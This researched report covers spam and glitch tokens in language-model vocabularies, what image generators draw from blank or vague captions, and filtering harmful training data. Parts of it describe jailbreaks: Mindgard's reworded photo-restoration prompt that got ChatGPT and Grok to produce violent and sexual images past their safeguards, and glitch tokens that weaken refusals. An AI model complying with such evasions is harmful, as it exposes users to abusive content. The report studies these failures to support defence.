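In March, AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, published the result of a repeated-token test that Garak, an automated scanner, ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model passed 254 of 256 attempts (99.2%). Garak checks only whether the output diverges, so the two failures are not evidence that the model copied training data. When this model diverges, it may write mathematics problems instead of web text, as it did for Morris.

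A model can score well on this test and still have memorized a lot of its training data. ChatGPT looked safe until the researchers tried a different kind of prompt. In experiments from August and September 2025, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found that people could still extract copyrighted training text from commercial models despite safeguards.

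## Vocabulary items made from spam and adult sites

A glitch token is a vocabulary item that a model rarely or never saw in training. One copy can be enough to make the model diverge, while a repetition prompt needs hundreds of copies of an ordinary word. Some glitch tokens are pieces of spam or pornographic advertising, because developers build a model's vocabulary automatically from scraped text.

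### How a phrase becomes a token

Most developers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a data compression method. It starts from single bytes (for English, single letters) and counts how often each pair of neighboring pieces occurs. It merges the most frequent pair into a new piece, then repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

In each round, BPE merges the most frequent pair of adjacent pieces, regardless of meaning. Suppose a tiny text contains "win" six times, "bin" three times and "wit" twice. The letters *i* and *n* occur together nine times, more than any other pair, so BPE first creates the piece "in". In the second round, the most frequent pair is *w* followed by "in", which occurs six times, so "win" becomes a token. "Bin" follows in the third round.

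Developers usually split English text at spaces before the merging starts, so a token rarely covers more than one word. Chinese has no spaces between words, so if spammers copy an advertising slogan onto enough pages, the merging can continue until the entire slogan is a single vocabulary item.

### From common phrase to glitch token

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* that DeepSeek built its vocabulary from only 24 gigabytes of text. A developer may also clean the training data after fixing the vocabulary, so a slogan that was common in the text used to build the vocabulary may hardly occur in the training data. The slogan's spelling doesn't help the model, which receives each token as a single number, not a string of characters.

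Merging can also leave rare tokens behind. In the tiny text, every "in" ends up inside "win" or "bin", so the token "in" never occurs alone. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Qwen3.8, the glitch token "rastructure", which is an intermediate step in building "Infrastructure". A glitch token therefore does not by itself show that the developer removed objectionable material.

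*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) first described the problem in GPT-2 and GPT-3. A follow-up by the same researchers, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), explains that they were clustering the vectors of the models' 50,257 tokens when they noticed strange strings near the center of the whole set. One was "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. Prompts containing such strings produced erratic answers, including insults aimed at Watkins. Many of the strings also made GPT-3's answers vary at temperature 0, where the same prompt should always give the same answer.

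*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) made the search systematic. Its method starts from vocabulary items that almost certainly never occurred in training, such as reserved entries. Training affects all unseen tokens similarly, so their vectors end up similar. The method ranks the other tokens by how closely their vectors resemble these, then tests the top candidates by asking the model to repeat them. The training data for OLMo, an earlier model family from the makers of Olmo 3, is public, so Land and Bartolo could confirm that the ranking picked out rare tokens.

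### Spam in the GPT-4o vocabulary

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o with a new vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, twice as many as GPT-4 had. Within days, Tianle Cai published a list of its longest Chinese tokens. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the longest was ten and a half characters long and advertised free pornographic videos. (A token can end partway through a Chinese character because BPE merges bytes, and each character takes three.) Experts quoted in the article blamed poor data cleaning.

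Zhang and colleagues had six experts and six students label the Chinese tokens in this vocabulary. They called a token polluted if its content was undesirable, uncommon or useless in mainstream Chinese. Some phrases look innocent, such as one that means "green grass" and is also the name of a pornographic app. When labelers were unsure, they searched Google for the exact phrase and checked whether at least three of the first five results were adult or gambling pages.

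The researchers judged 773 (46.6%) of the tokens with more than two Chinese characters to be polluted. Gambling accounted for 459 and adult content for 219, and the rest were mostly phrases from video sites and meaningless fragments. The abstract of the conference version by Zhang and colleagues gives 23%, which matches the share in the team's full labeled set, where 912 of 3,920 Chinese tokens were polluted.

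The team used a classifier trained on these labels to check other companies' vocabularies. It flagged 48 long tokens (1.00%) in the vocabulary shared by Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. These included the names of a popular mobile game and a mainstream streaming service, so the true share of spam is probably lower. The team found no polluted tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary, but that vocabulary has few long Chinese tokens. Llama 3, which reuses about 100,000 of OpenAI's older tokens and adds 28,000, has only about 104 such tokens.

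The team also asked OpenAI's models to explain and repeat the tokens. GPT-4o correctly explained 88.0% of normal Chinese tokens but only 43.7% of polluted ones, and it repeated 96.0% of the normal ones but only 54.2% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary builds the same phrases from smaller tokens, repeated all of them. It correctly explained 86.1% of the normal phrases and 72.2% of the polluted ones. The polluted phrases are therefore somewhat harder to explain even when split into smaller tokens, but most of GPT-4o's difficulty comes from encoding each one as a single token.

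When the models failed, they tended to produce other polluted tokens. Zhang and colleagues suspect that spam pages list such phrases one after another, so the model learns in pretraining to predict one from another, and later training never teaches it anything else about them. As evidence, they show a Chinese news page from mC4, a multilingual dataset drawn from Common Crawl. The news is normal, but gambling phrases fill the top and bottom of the page, and the name of one lottery game occurs 67 times. The explanation is plausible, although a single page can't establish it. It would also mean that these tokens occurred in the training data, unlike glitch tokens the model has never seen.

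### Estimating frequency from a token's number

BPE numbers tokens roughly in the order it creates them, so frequent ones tend to have low numbers. Zhang and colleagues used this to estimate how common a phrase was in text they couldn't see. They built vocabularies from public datasets, counted how often each token occurred, and fitted a curve of the form

$$F(i) = e^{a}\, i^{\,b}$$

where *i* is the token's number, *F* its frequency, and *a* and *b* are constants, with *b* negative. The real frequencies scatter widely, so the team fitted three curves, for the bottom, middle and top of the range. To estimate the polluted share of a dataset's Chinese text, they multiplied each token's middle estimate by its length, added up the results for the polluted tokens, and divided by the total for all Chinese tokens.

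On mC4, where the estimate could be checked, the method gave 3.13%, which was almost half again as high as the actual figure of 2.14%. Both figures count only the polluted phrases, so the share of pages containing some spam could be much higher. The audits of English web text counted pages, so their results are not comparable with these figures.

When the team applied the curves from one dataset to another, over 96% of the true frequencies usually fell between the top and bottom curves. For Dolma, an English dataset, only 60% to 69% did. Even a frequency between those curves may be far from the middle estimate.

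The team's best-known estimate concerns the name of a Japanese adult film performer, which is token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. From the token's position, the team estimated that the name made up 0.000085% of the text. It then divided this figure by the name's share of the text on web pages that mention it, and concluded that such pages made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. As a check, the team mixed such pages into a public dataset at that rate and built a new vocabulary, in which the name became token 181,497. This result is consistent with the 0.5% estimate, but a different mix of surrounding text could put the token in the same place.

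Zhang and colleagues also say that the name occurs about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello". However, that word is token 188,633, so the two have nearly the same frequency on the curve. Most of the 2.6-fold difference seems to come from the length weighting, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

The larger uncertainty is that a token's number reflects the text used to build the vocabulary. If OpenAI removed spam before training GPT-4o, the model may have seen much less of it than these estimates suggest.

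### Which phrases the models had seen

GPT-5 and the downloadable gpt-oss models use the GPT-4o vocabulary. In September 2025, the researcher Lennart Finke looked for evidence of what the models had seen in training by measuring the length, or norm, of each token's input vector in gpt-oss. About 936 tokens, most of them reserved entries, had vectors of length near 2, which suggests that they never occurred in training. Common English words such as "code" had lengths around 200, as did Chinese phrases from gambling and adult sites. Finke could not explain why rare spam phrases had such long vectors, so length alone doesn't show how often the model saw them.

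Finke took about 50 of the Chinese tokens with the longest vectors and asked five OpenAI models to translate each one and name its language, four times per model. GPT-5 was right every time for 18 tokens and wrong every time for 19. Both gpt-oss models consistently recognized a phrase advertising free explicit videos, and GPT-5 recognized it in two or three of its four tries. Anthropic's Claude 4, used as a control, translated every phrase correctly.

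A model has no direct access to the characters inside a token, so a correct translation is good evidence that the token occurred in its training data. A wrong translation is weaker evidence that the token was absent, because it may have appeared too few times for the model to learn its meaning.

The test can't show where the models saw the phrases, but Finke noticed that the recognized ones tended to have more search results on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The rank correlation between the number of results and the number of correct answers was 0.448, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. GitHub hosts spam projects, but also blocklists that programmers use to filter out pornography and gambling. A model could learn roughly what a phrase means from such a list without reading a page from an adult site. The correlation doesn't prove that GitHub was the source, since phrases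 that are common there may be common elsewhere too.

Finke concluded that the models were trained on phrases from adult websites. Such sites do use these phrases, but that doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the sites themselves. The phrases could also have come from spam on otherwise ordinary pages, like the news page in mC4. OpenAI's description of the gpt-oss data is too general to show where the phrases came from.

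Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, examined a different part of gpt-oss-120b, the matrix that scores every token when the model chooses its next word, and measured how strongly each token figures in the matrix's main patterns. The average was 9.95, but a dense group of Chinese lottery and gambling phrases measured about 0.87, three standard deviations lower and only just above the reserved entries. The model had apparently learned very little about when to write these phrases. With Finke's results, this suggests that the model learned some spam tokens but hardly uses others.

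Several of the strongest patterns in Qwen2.5-1.5B's matrix grouped words that Miyashita considered too offensive to print, which suggests that these words were common in the training data. The groups were present in both the base model and the tuned version, so alignment had not removed them. Using the same analysis, Miyashita found no such groups in gpt-oss-120b or Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

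### What reaches the user

When a spam slogan is a single token in the vocabulary, the model can write ten characters of scraped advertising in one step without having memorized any document. The slogan shows what was in the text used to build the vocabulary, but one token is far too short to count as a copy in the extraction studies.

Such phrases sometimes appear in response to ordinary requests. In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, users describe GPT-5.2 writing strings of lottery slogans when it should have called a software function. One user saw Chinese text only once the conversation was long. In another discussion, *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a user could no longer reproduce the problem after removing two optional settings. The vocabulary explains where the phrases come from, so the output isn't evidence of a break-in,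 but it doesn't explain what triggers them.

In these reports, the output is mostly the names of lotteries and betting sites. Such output can break an application, but it is very different from a hateful essay or a pornographic story. The failures in Zhang and colleagues' tests are similar, mainly nonsense and more spam phrases.

Glitch tokens can also weaken a model's refusals. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests for each model they tested, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4%. When the team replaced most of the glitch tokens with ordinary tokens that spell the same text, the rate fell to 6.1%, so the difference comes from the tokens and not the wording. But these prompts asked for something harmful, so the result doesn't show that a glitch token alone would produce harmful material.

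### Have newer vocabularies been cleaned?

OpenAI kept the GPT-4o vocabulary for its next generation of models. Zhang and colleagues confirmed in August 2025 that GPT-5 used it, and a newsletter post, *The Invisible Upgrade*, lists it for the later GPT-5 models. In 2026, users in the OpenAI forum thread *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* reported the same kind of lottery slogans from GPT-5.4. The evidence for GPT-6 is weaker. Tang and colleagues cite a user's report that the model got stuck repeating a token, but that can also happen with a clean vocabulary.

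For other developers, the best recent figures come from Tang and colleagues, who tested every vocabulary item in ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Google's Gemma 4. The models failed at least one of three tasks on 12% to 20% of the items: repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters. This very broad test measures how well a model handles its tokens, not how many are spam. For example, two Llama 3.1 models with the same vocabulary had failure rates of 17% and 12%. Qwen3.8 has a much larger vocabulary than the Qwen models that Zhang and colleagues examined, so their 1% figure may not apply to it.

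Developers can't easily clean a vocabulary once they have trained a model on it. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merges that produce glitch tokens, they also broke longer words that depend on those merges. Without "rastructure", for example, the tokenizer can't build "Infrastructure". The total number of faulty tokens rose in both models they tried.

It worked better to leave the vocabulary alone and replace each glitch token in the user's input with an equivalent series of ordinary tokens. This repaired 85% of the glitch tokens without harming normal ones. But it changes only the model's input, so it doesn't prevent the model from generating a lottery slogan unprompted.

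## Image generators given no subject

For an image generator, the equivalent of an empty text prompt is a blank caption. Developers train many diffusion models on some blank captions because classifier-free guidance, a common technique for making pictures match their captions, depends on it. The technique also determines what the model draws when it has no caption.

### What a blank caption does

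A diffusion model makes a picture by repeatedly estimating the noise in an image and removing a little of it. An earlier technique steered this process with a separate classifier, which measured at each step how well the unfinished picture matched the requested label. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, showed that the generator could be steered without a classifier. During training, the software replaces some captions at random with a blank, usually 10% of them according to *Scene Graph Conditioning in Latent Diffusion* (2023), so a single network learns to estimate the noise with and without a caption.

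When generating a picture, the software makes both estimates at every step and combines them:

$$\hat{e} = e(x,\varnothing) + w\,[\,e(x,c) - e(x,\varnothing)\,]$$

Here *x* is the unfinished picture, *c* is the caption, ∅ is the blank, and *e* is the network's estimate of the noise. The weight *w* sets how much the caption counts. *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same convention, in which a weight of 0 ignores the caption, 1 leaves the captioned estimate unchanged, and anything higher exaggerates the caption's effect. If the network's estimate for one pixel is 0.20 without the caption and 0.24 with it, a weight of 7.5 gives a combined estimate of 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50.

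If the caption is blank, the two estimates are identical, so the bracket is zero at any weight. Only *e(x,∅)* remains, and the model draws from its learned distribution, as a base language model does after the start marker. If a model had fitted LAION-5B perfectly, about 3% of these pictures would be unsafe. Stable Diffusion's rate could be higher or lower, because its developers trained it on the English part of the collection and then on subsets chosen for resolution and visual appeal.

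Guidance makes a large difference once the prompt contains even a slight hint. By Ho and Salimans' reasoning, it roughly amounts to drawing from

$$p_w(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\left(\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}\right)^{w}$$

Suppose that 3% of the training images show nudity, and that a certain vague caption is twice as common with those images as with the rest. At a guidance weight of 1, about 6% of the pictures generated for that caption would show nudity. At a weight of 7.5, the factor of 2 becomes 2⁷·⁵, or about 181, and the share rises to 85%. Ho and Salimans point out that real networks don't follow the formula exactly, so the effect in practice may be much smaller. Even so, a test with a blank caption is a poor guide to what two or three vague words would produce.

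No published study appears to have measured how often a large image generator produces unsafe pictures from a blank caption. The nearest evidence on whether generators copy training images without a prompt comes from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, but the captionless models in that paper were small and trained on thumbnails, so they are a weak basis for conclusions about Stable Diffusion. Measuring the rate of unsafe pictures would take little computing power. If the true rate were 3%, about 1,100 pictures would be enough to estimate it to within one percentage point, provided that somebody could judge them accurately.

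### Pictures for words the model doesn't know

People seldom submit a blank prompt, but they do type words that the generator never learned. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and Oppenlaender, 2025) reports that such words can lead Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to produce "default images", which closely resemble each other even though the prompts have nothing in common.

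The researchers wrote six kinds of prompt that people might plausibly use: rare names, misspelled words, web addresses, Finnish words, abbreviations or syllables, and glitch tokens known from language models. They searched for the prompts in an index of 5.8 billion image-caption pairs and prioritized those with no match. This check is only indirect because the index may differ from Midjourney's training data. They generated 440 images with fixed settings, and two of the researchers sorted the images by eye.

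One of the ten default images identified, nicknamed "Lady-Birdhead", appeared for many unrelated prompts with only slight variations. The images commonly featured portraits of women, birds, flowers and masks in a painterly, surreal style. Their descriptions include some dark themes, but no pornography or gore.

Part of the resemblance arises because the researchers used the same seed, the number that fixes the starting noise, for every prompt. If Midjourney uses classifier-free guidance and the network has learned no meaning for a word, its noise prediction with the prompt, *e(x,c)*, will be close to its prediction without one, *e(x,∅)*, and the same noise should lead to nearly the same picture. When the researchers changed the seed, the same prompt gave different default images, although women and birds still appeared often. The recurring themes are therefore better evidence about the model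 than the recurring pictures.

Those themes probably aren't a fair sample of the web, which also contains product photos, maps and screenshots. Midjourney's choice of training images, or later tuning for attractive pictures, could explain the difference. Versions 6.0 and 6.1 produced the same default images, while 5.1 and 5.2 produced others that looked more surreal. Simonen and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on generic or frequent visual patterns, and that memorization may reinforce this. They didn't compare the default images with training data, so any of them could be a near-copy of a training image or a new picture.

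The effect disappeared when the researchers put the same unknown words into longer prompts. Midjourney then depicted the familiar words, such as "computer", and often ignored the rest. A model may also associate a word that looks like nonsense with a particular subject. Simonen and colleagues cite earlier work by Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis, who found that an invented phrase consistently made OpenAI's DALL-E 2 draw birds. Anyone who uses gibberish as a subjectless prompt would have to check for such associations first.

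### Short and innocent-looking prompts

The evidence is better for vague prompts that contain familiar words. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, first released in 2022, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion two-word prompts that combined a nationality with the word "body". They generated 100 images for each of 50 countries and used the NudeNet classifier to look for exposed genitals. It found them in 35% of the images on average, and in more than 75% for Japan.

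The team also retrieved the 100 training images that CLIP placed closest to each phrase. On average, about 22% of these showed explicit nudity, compared with 90% for Japan. Japan was far above the average in both the training data and the output, which is good evidence that the model learned the association from the data. The average was higher in the output than in the data, which is consistent with guidance exaggerating a hint. But the closest matches to a phrase are not a random sample of what the model learned about it, so the gap could have other causes. The word "body" is itself a hint, so a blank caption would probably produce much less nudity.

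The same paper introduced a benchmark called I2P (inappropriate image prompts), with 4,703 prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion. The team searched Lexica, a website that collects such prompts and the resulting images, for 26 terms covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Lexica matches search terms to the images, not to the wording of the prompts, so a prompt could enter the benchmark without containing an offensive word. The Perspective API rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic.

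The team generated ten images from each prompt and checked them with NudeNet and Q16, a classifier for a wider range of offensive images. At least one of the two flagged 39% of the images. The rate ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. Results also varied greatly between prompts, and the worst of any 25 could be expected to produce inappropriate images 96% of the time.

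Schramowski and colleagues estimate that these classifiers wrongly flag about 9% of images. If they miss no inappropriate images, the true share of such images is about 33%, since (0.39 − 0.09)/0.91 = 0.33. An error rate of 9% is tolerable on this benchmark but would be too high for a test of blank captions, where harmful pictures might make up only 3% of the output.

Even the corrected figure doesn't describe ordinary use, because the team chose prompts that were likely to produce inappropriate images. The prompts aren't degenerate either, since they average 20 tokens and usually have a definite subject. A prompt with a low toxicity score can still describe a crime. One example asks, in polite language, for an armed robbery from the point of view of the shop's cat. The benchmark does show that blocking offensive words would accomplish little, because the correlation between a prompt's toxicity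 and the inappropriateness of its images was only 0.22.

Schramowski and colleagues' remedy adds a third noise estimate, for a text that lists unwanted content such as violence and nudity. The software then steers away from that text:

$$\hat{e} = e(x,\varnothing) + w\,[\,e(x,c) - e(x,\varnothing) - \gamma\,]$$

The term γ is the direction from the blank estimate towards the unwanted content, and the software applies it only to the parts of the picture that seem to be moving towards that content. The strongest setting cut the share of images the classifiers flagged from 39% to 9%, which is roughly the classifiers' own error rate. In the test with nationalities, a milder setting cut the share of images with nudity from 35% to about 9% on average, and to 12% for Japan.

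This method should work even with a blank caption. The two caption terms cancel, but −*w*γ remains and pushes the picture away from the unwanted content. A filter that looks for harmful words in the prompt would find nothing. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) proposes two defenses. The first modifies unsafe words, so it couldn't help with a blank prompt, but the second adds a suffix that steers the model towards safe images, so it might. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) also intervenes while the model is generating the picture, but it targets adversarial prompts, which people design to get around safeguards.

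### Restoring a photograph that isn't there

In a chat product, a language model receives the user's request first and determines how to handle it if it makes no sense. Ludditus (2026), in *Gemini's Nano Banana 2 can hallucinate images it was never given*, described asking Google's Gemini to redraw a picture of a fat cat and a mouse without attaching the picture. Gemini produced an image anyway. The request named the animals and asked for a childish style, so it left few details for Gemini to fill in.

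A much more open-ended request also spread on social media. Users asked ChatGPT to restore a photograph they hadn't attached, and many got strange or frightening pictures. When Gangwar tried it for an article in June, ChatGPT replied that there was no image, but it produced weird and sometimes disgusting scenes after Gangwar uploaded a blank white one. Gemini returned the white image unchanged but invented pictures when nothing was attached. Most were harmless, but Gangwar thought the third bordered on illegal, and Android Authority didn't publish it. A few attempts by one journalist can't establish how often either product fails this way.

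ChatGPT told Gangwar that it had "hallucinated" a scene because the upload contained nothing to recover. This may be true, but a chatbot's explanation of its own behavior is more generated text, not a record of what the software did.

Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, reported much worse pictures in *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*. The company says its researchers examined a viral prompt in early May and found that changing a word or two led ChatGPT to produce images of torture and sexual abuse. *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a BBC report republished by Capital FM on 18 June, describes pictures of dead and bound women and notes that all the people shown were artificial adults. Accounts of the alteration differ. The BBC report says it left the subject open, Mindgard describes it as a signal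 that the usual limits were off, and Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) describes it as a false suggestion that the original picture was graphic.

Mindgard informed OpenAI in May but received only an automated reply. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt, but Mindgard found that further small changes still got past them. Malwarebytes says OpenAI's documentation describes two checks, a text classifier that screens requests and a reasoning model that examines the finished picture. A request with no stated subject gives the classifier little to flag. The reasoning model should have stopped the pictures regardless of the wording, so its failure is more serious.

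On 14 July, Mindgard reported that the same prompt also worked on Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI. Grok's pictures looked like horror films and magazine shoots, while ChatGPT's looked like leaked crime-scene photographs. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios reporters tried the prompt for *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, but Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Neither account gives the number of attempts or the share that produced harmful pictures.

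### Three explanations for the violent pictures

Mindgard believes the pictures show what was in the training data. Jim Nightingale, the researcher who found the problem, wrote that a dead woman in one of them was "based on someone", or was a compilation of images of murdered women. In its post about Grok, Mindgard argues more generally that if developers train a model on offensive images, safeguards can't reliably stop it from reproducing that material.

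A generator that draws convincing wounds almost certainly learned from pictures what wounds look like, but those pictures could have come from horror films, medical photographs, news reports or video games, and the generator could then have combined the wound with an ordinary portrait. Nightingale's claim about a real victim needs stronger evidence. Nobody has shown a training image that matches any of these pictures, and outsiders can't search for one because neither OpenAI nor SpaceXAI has made its image data public.

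The models would probably not draw such scenes often without steering, since a sample from the whole learned distribution would usually be an ordinary picture. By Mindgard's own account, the original viral prompt produced images that were only creepy, and changing a word or two made them far worse. The training data was the same in both cases, so the change in wording must have made the difference.

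The second explanation is that the chat model makes up a scene and passes it to the image generator as a detailed prompt. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, explains that a language model such as GPT-5.5 automatically revises the user's prompt before a separate image model draws the picture. In the guide's example, the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds a mood the user didn't request, with "cute and friendly" animals and a heartwarming style.

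According to Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide*, ChatGPT is more likely to rewrite a prompt that lacks description. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, which covers the older DALL-E 3, says that developers can't turn the rewriting off and that one prompt can lead to many variants. That would explain why the same request gave different scenes.

If ChatGPT rewrote Mindgard's request, the image generator received a description rather than a prompt without a subject, and guidance would have pulled the picture strongly towards that description. The violent idea would then have come from the language model, whose training text probably includes crime novels and news reports. The idea would still have come from training data, but not necessarily from images of real victims.

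The BBC report gives two titles that ChatGPT attached to its pictures, "Grim crime scene aftermath" and "abandoned in fear and restraint". These show that the system described the scenes in words at some point, but possibly only after drawing them. The revised prompts would be better evidence. OpenAI returns them to developers with each image, so a researcher could repeat the request through the developer interface and read them. The language model invented the bloody scene if the revised prompt already described it, and the image generator supplied it if the revised prompt was as vague as the request. ChatGPT may work differently from the developer interface, so OpenAI's own logs would be more reliable evidence.

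The third explanation is that the request contained a hint. A photograph that needs restoring suggests something old and damaged, which could account for some of the eerie pictures from the original request. The altered request may have hinted at much more. OpenAI's published rules, as quoted by the BBC, bar ChatGPT from generating erotica or extreme gore in most contexts. Mindgard's pictures showed sex and gore, as one would expect if the wording steered the model toward forbidden content. On this explanation, a prompt can leave the subject open, as Mindgard says its prompt did, and still narrow the choice to a few subjects.

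Researchers could test the hint's effect by running the original request, Mindgard's altered version and a version with a harmless hint several hundred times each, and counting the violent pictures. If only the altered request produced many, its hint would be the main cause. It can't be the only cause, because Gangwar got at least one very disturbing picture from Gemini without Mindgard's alteration.

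Mindgard used the same prompt on Grok, so the wording alone can't explain why one system produced amateur-looking photographs and the other staged ones. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told Axios that the difference could stem from the training material. It could also come from how each chat model rewrites prompts, how each company tuned its image generator, or which pictures its filters let through. Midjourney's default style changed between versions, so a difference in style between two companies' products is weak evidence about any particular kind of training image.

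The three explanations are compatible, and the most likely account combines them. The wording suggested forbidden content, the chat model may have turned that suggestion into a scene, and the image generator drew it using what it had learned from its training images. OpenAI could address the second step without retraining anything by checking the chat model's revised prompt for violent or sexual content before it reaches the image generator. If the revised prompts were harmless, the company would have to examine the image generator and its training data instead.

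## Filtering harmful material before training

Developers can remove harmful material from a scraped dataset before training on it. This lowers the share of unsafe items in the dataset, which is the baseline for how often a model produces harmful output from an empty prompt. Most pipelines start with fast checks that can run on billions of items, then run slower ones on what is left.

### From site blocklists to human checks

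A site blocklist takes little compute to apply to a whole crawl, but it misses unlisted sites. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes the use of UT1, a set of blocklists that schools use to control internet access. Its adult section, which the maintainer updates two or three times a week, has about 3.7 million records. The section includes some social networks where users post adult material, so it can remove harmless posts along with pornography.

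*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of blocking common but not standardized. The same is true of harm filters in general. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveys 55 technical reports on language models and their data, and sorts the filters into eight strategies.

A word list filters pages by the words they contain. The list that Google's researchers used for C4 was first made to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It ignores context and misses hateful pages that avoid the listed words. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran this list, a list of slurs and two classifiers over sentences from Common Crawl. All four let through an advertisement for sexual webcam shows, and one classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors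 examine warts.

A classifier scores each item, and the developer sets the score above which items are removed. OpenAI's 2022 post *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company built classifiers for violent and sexual images. It started with a few hundred examples of each category. Human labelers then checked images that the classifier had flagged, which reduced false alarms but didn't help find the harmful images it had missed. To find those, the company trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labeled images, and noted which harmful images they tended to miss. It then searched the unlabeled data for similar images and had people label them.

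OpenAI set the thresholds so low that the filters removed about 5% of the dataset, although most of the removed images broke none of its rules. It reasoned that teaching a model something later is much easier than making it forget what it has learned. For text, a filter can use a language model to measure how likely certain offensive phrases are to follow a document. According to *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), models trained on data filtered this way had lower maximum toxicity than models trained on data filtered with a word list.

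Hash matching detects known illegal images, which most developers can't lawfully collect to train their own classifier. The search of LAION-5B showed that it misses new material and may miss altered copies. Human reviewers can judge context better than any of these tools, but they can examine only a small sample, so developers mainly have them label examples and review doubtful cases. Reviewers also disagree with each other. The two annotators who judged 500 sentences for Stranisci and colleagues gave the same answer 85% of the time, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.46, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

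### What a 90% filter leaves behind

Suppose a dataset has 7.94 million images, of which 96,000 (1.21%) are unsafe. A filter that catches 90% of the unsafe images and removes nothing else leaves 9,600, or 0.12% of the remaining images. If a model fitted its training data perfectly, the filter would reduce the chance of getting at least one unsafe image from 100 blank captions from 70% to 12%.

Real filters also remove harmless images. Let *u* be the unsafe share before filtering, *r* the fraction of unsafe images that the filter catches, and *f* the fraction of harmless images that it removes by mistake. The unsafe share afterwards is

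$$u' = \frac{u(1-r)}{u(1-r) + (1-u)(1-f)}$$

With *f* at 5%, the unsafe share in the example is 0.13%, almost the same as before. But the filter now removes about 392,000 harmless images along with 86,400 unsafe ones, so more than four in five of its deletions are mistakes. When harmful material is rare, most of the items that even a fairly accurate filter removes are harmless.

The starting figure also depends on the classifier used. The 96,000 unsafe images come from *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), which labeled 7.94 million images with LlavaGuard, a classifier for nine kinds of unsafe content. Three other safety classifiers flagged 1.7%, 2.4% and 12.8% of the same images as unsafe.

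### Image generators trained on more or less unsafe data

Friedrich and colleagues tested how much the share of unsafe images in the training data affects what an image generator produces. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on seven versions of their dataset: the original, three smaller versions drawn from it, one with all 96,000 unsafe images removed, and two with those images duplicated to raise the unsafe share. Each model generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, which are likely to elicit unsafe content. They assessed the images with LlavaGuard.

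| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe outputs, safe prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts | Unsafe outputs, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 0.6% | 23.8% | 21.5% |
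| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 1.4% | 26.0% | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 1.5% | 29.0% | 26.2% |

In the four large datasets, unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 26.4% as the share of unsafe images rose from 0 to 9.6%. The increase from 0 to 1.2% added four percentage points, while the increase from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. However, the additional unsafe images were all duplicates, so the highest level had almost nine copies of each original. A dataset with 829,000 different unsafe images might have had a larger effect.

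Ninety percent of the test prompts were adversarial, so the overall rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. With safe prompts, about 1% of the pictures were classified as unsafe in every condition, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to classifier errors. If only 1% of prompts were adversarial, the cleanest and most contaminated models would differ by about a tenth of a percentage point.

The team designed the smaller datasets to test whether the share or the number of unsafe images matters. When 1.2% of the images were unsafe, the models trained on one million and on 7.94 million images had similar rates, although the larger dataset contained eight times as many unsafe images. When the team put all 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of one million, the rate rose to 26.2%. A developer with a larger dataset would therefore have to catch the same fraction of unsafe images, and so delete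 more of them, to get the same benefit. The model trained on only 100,000 images did worse than its share of unsafe images would suggest, perhaps because such a small dataset has too little variety.

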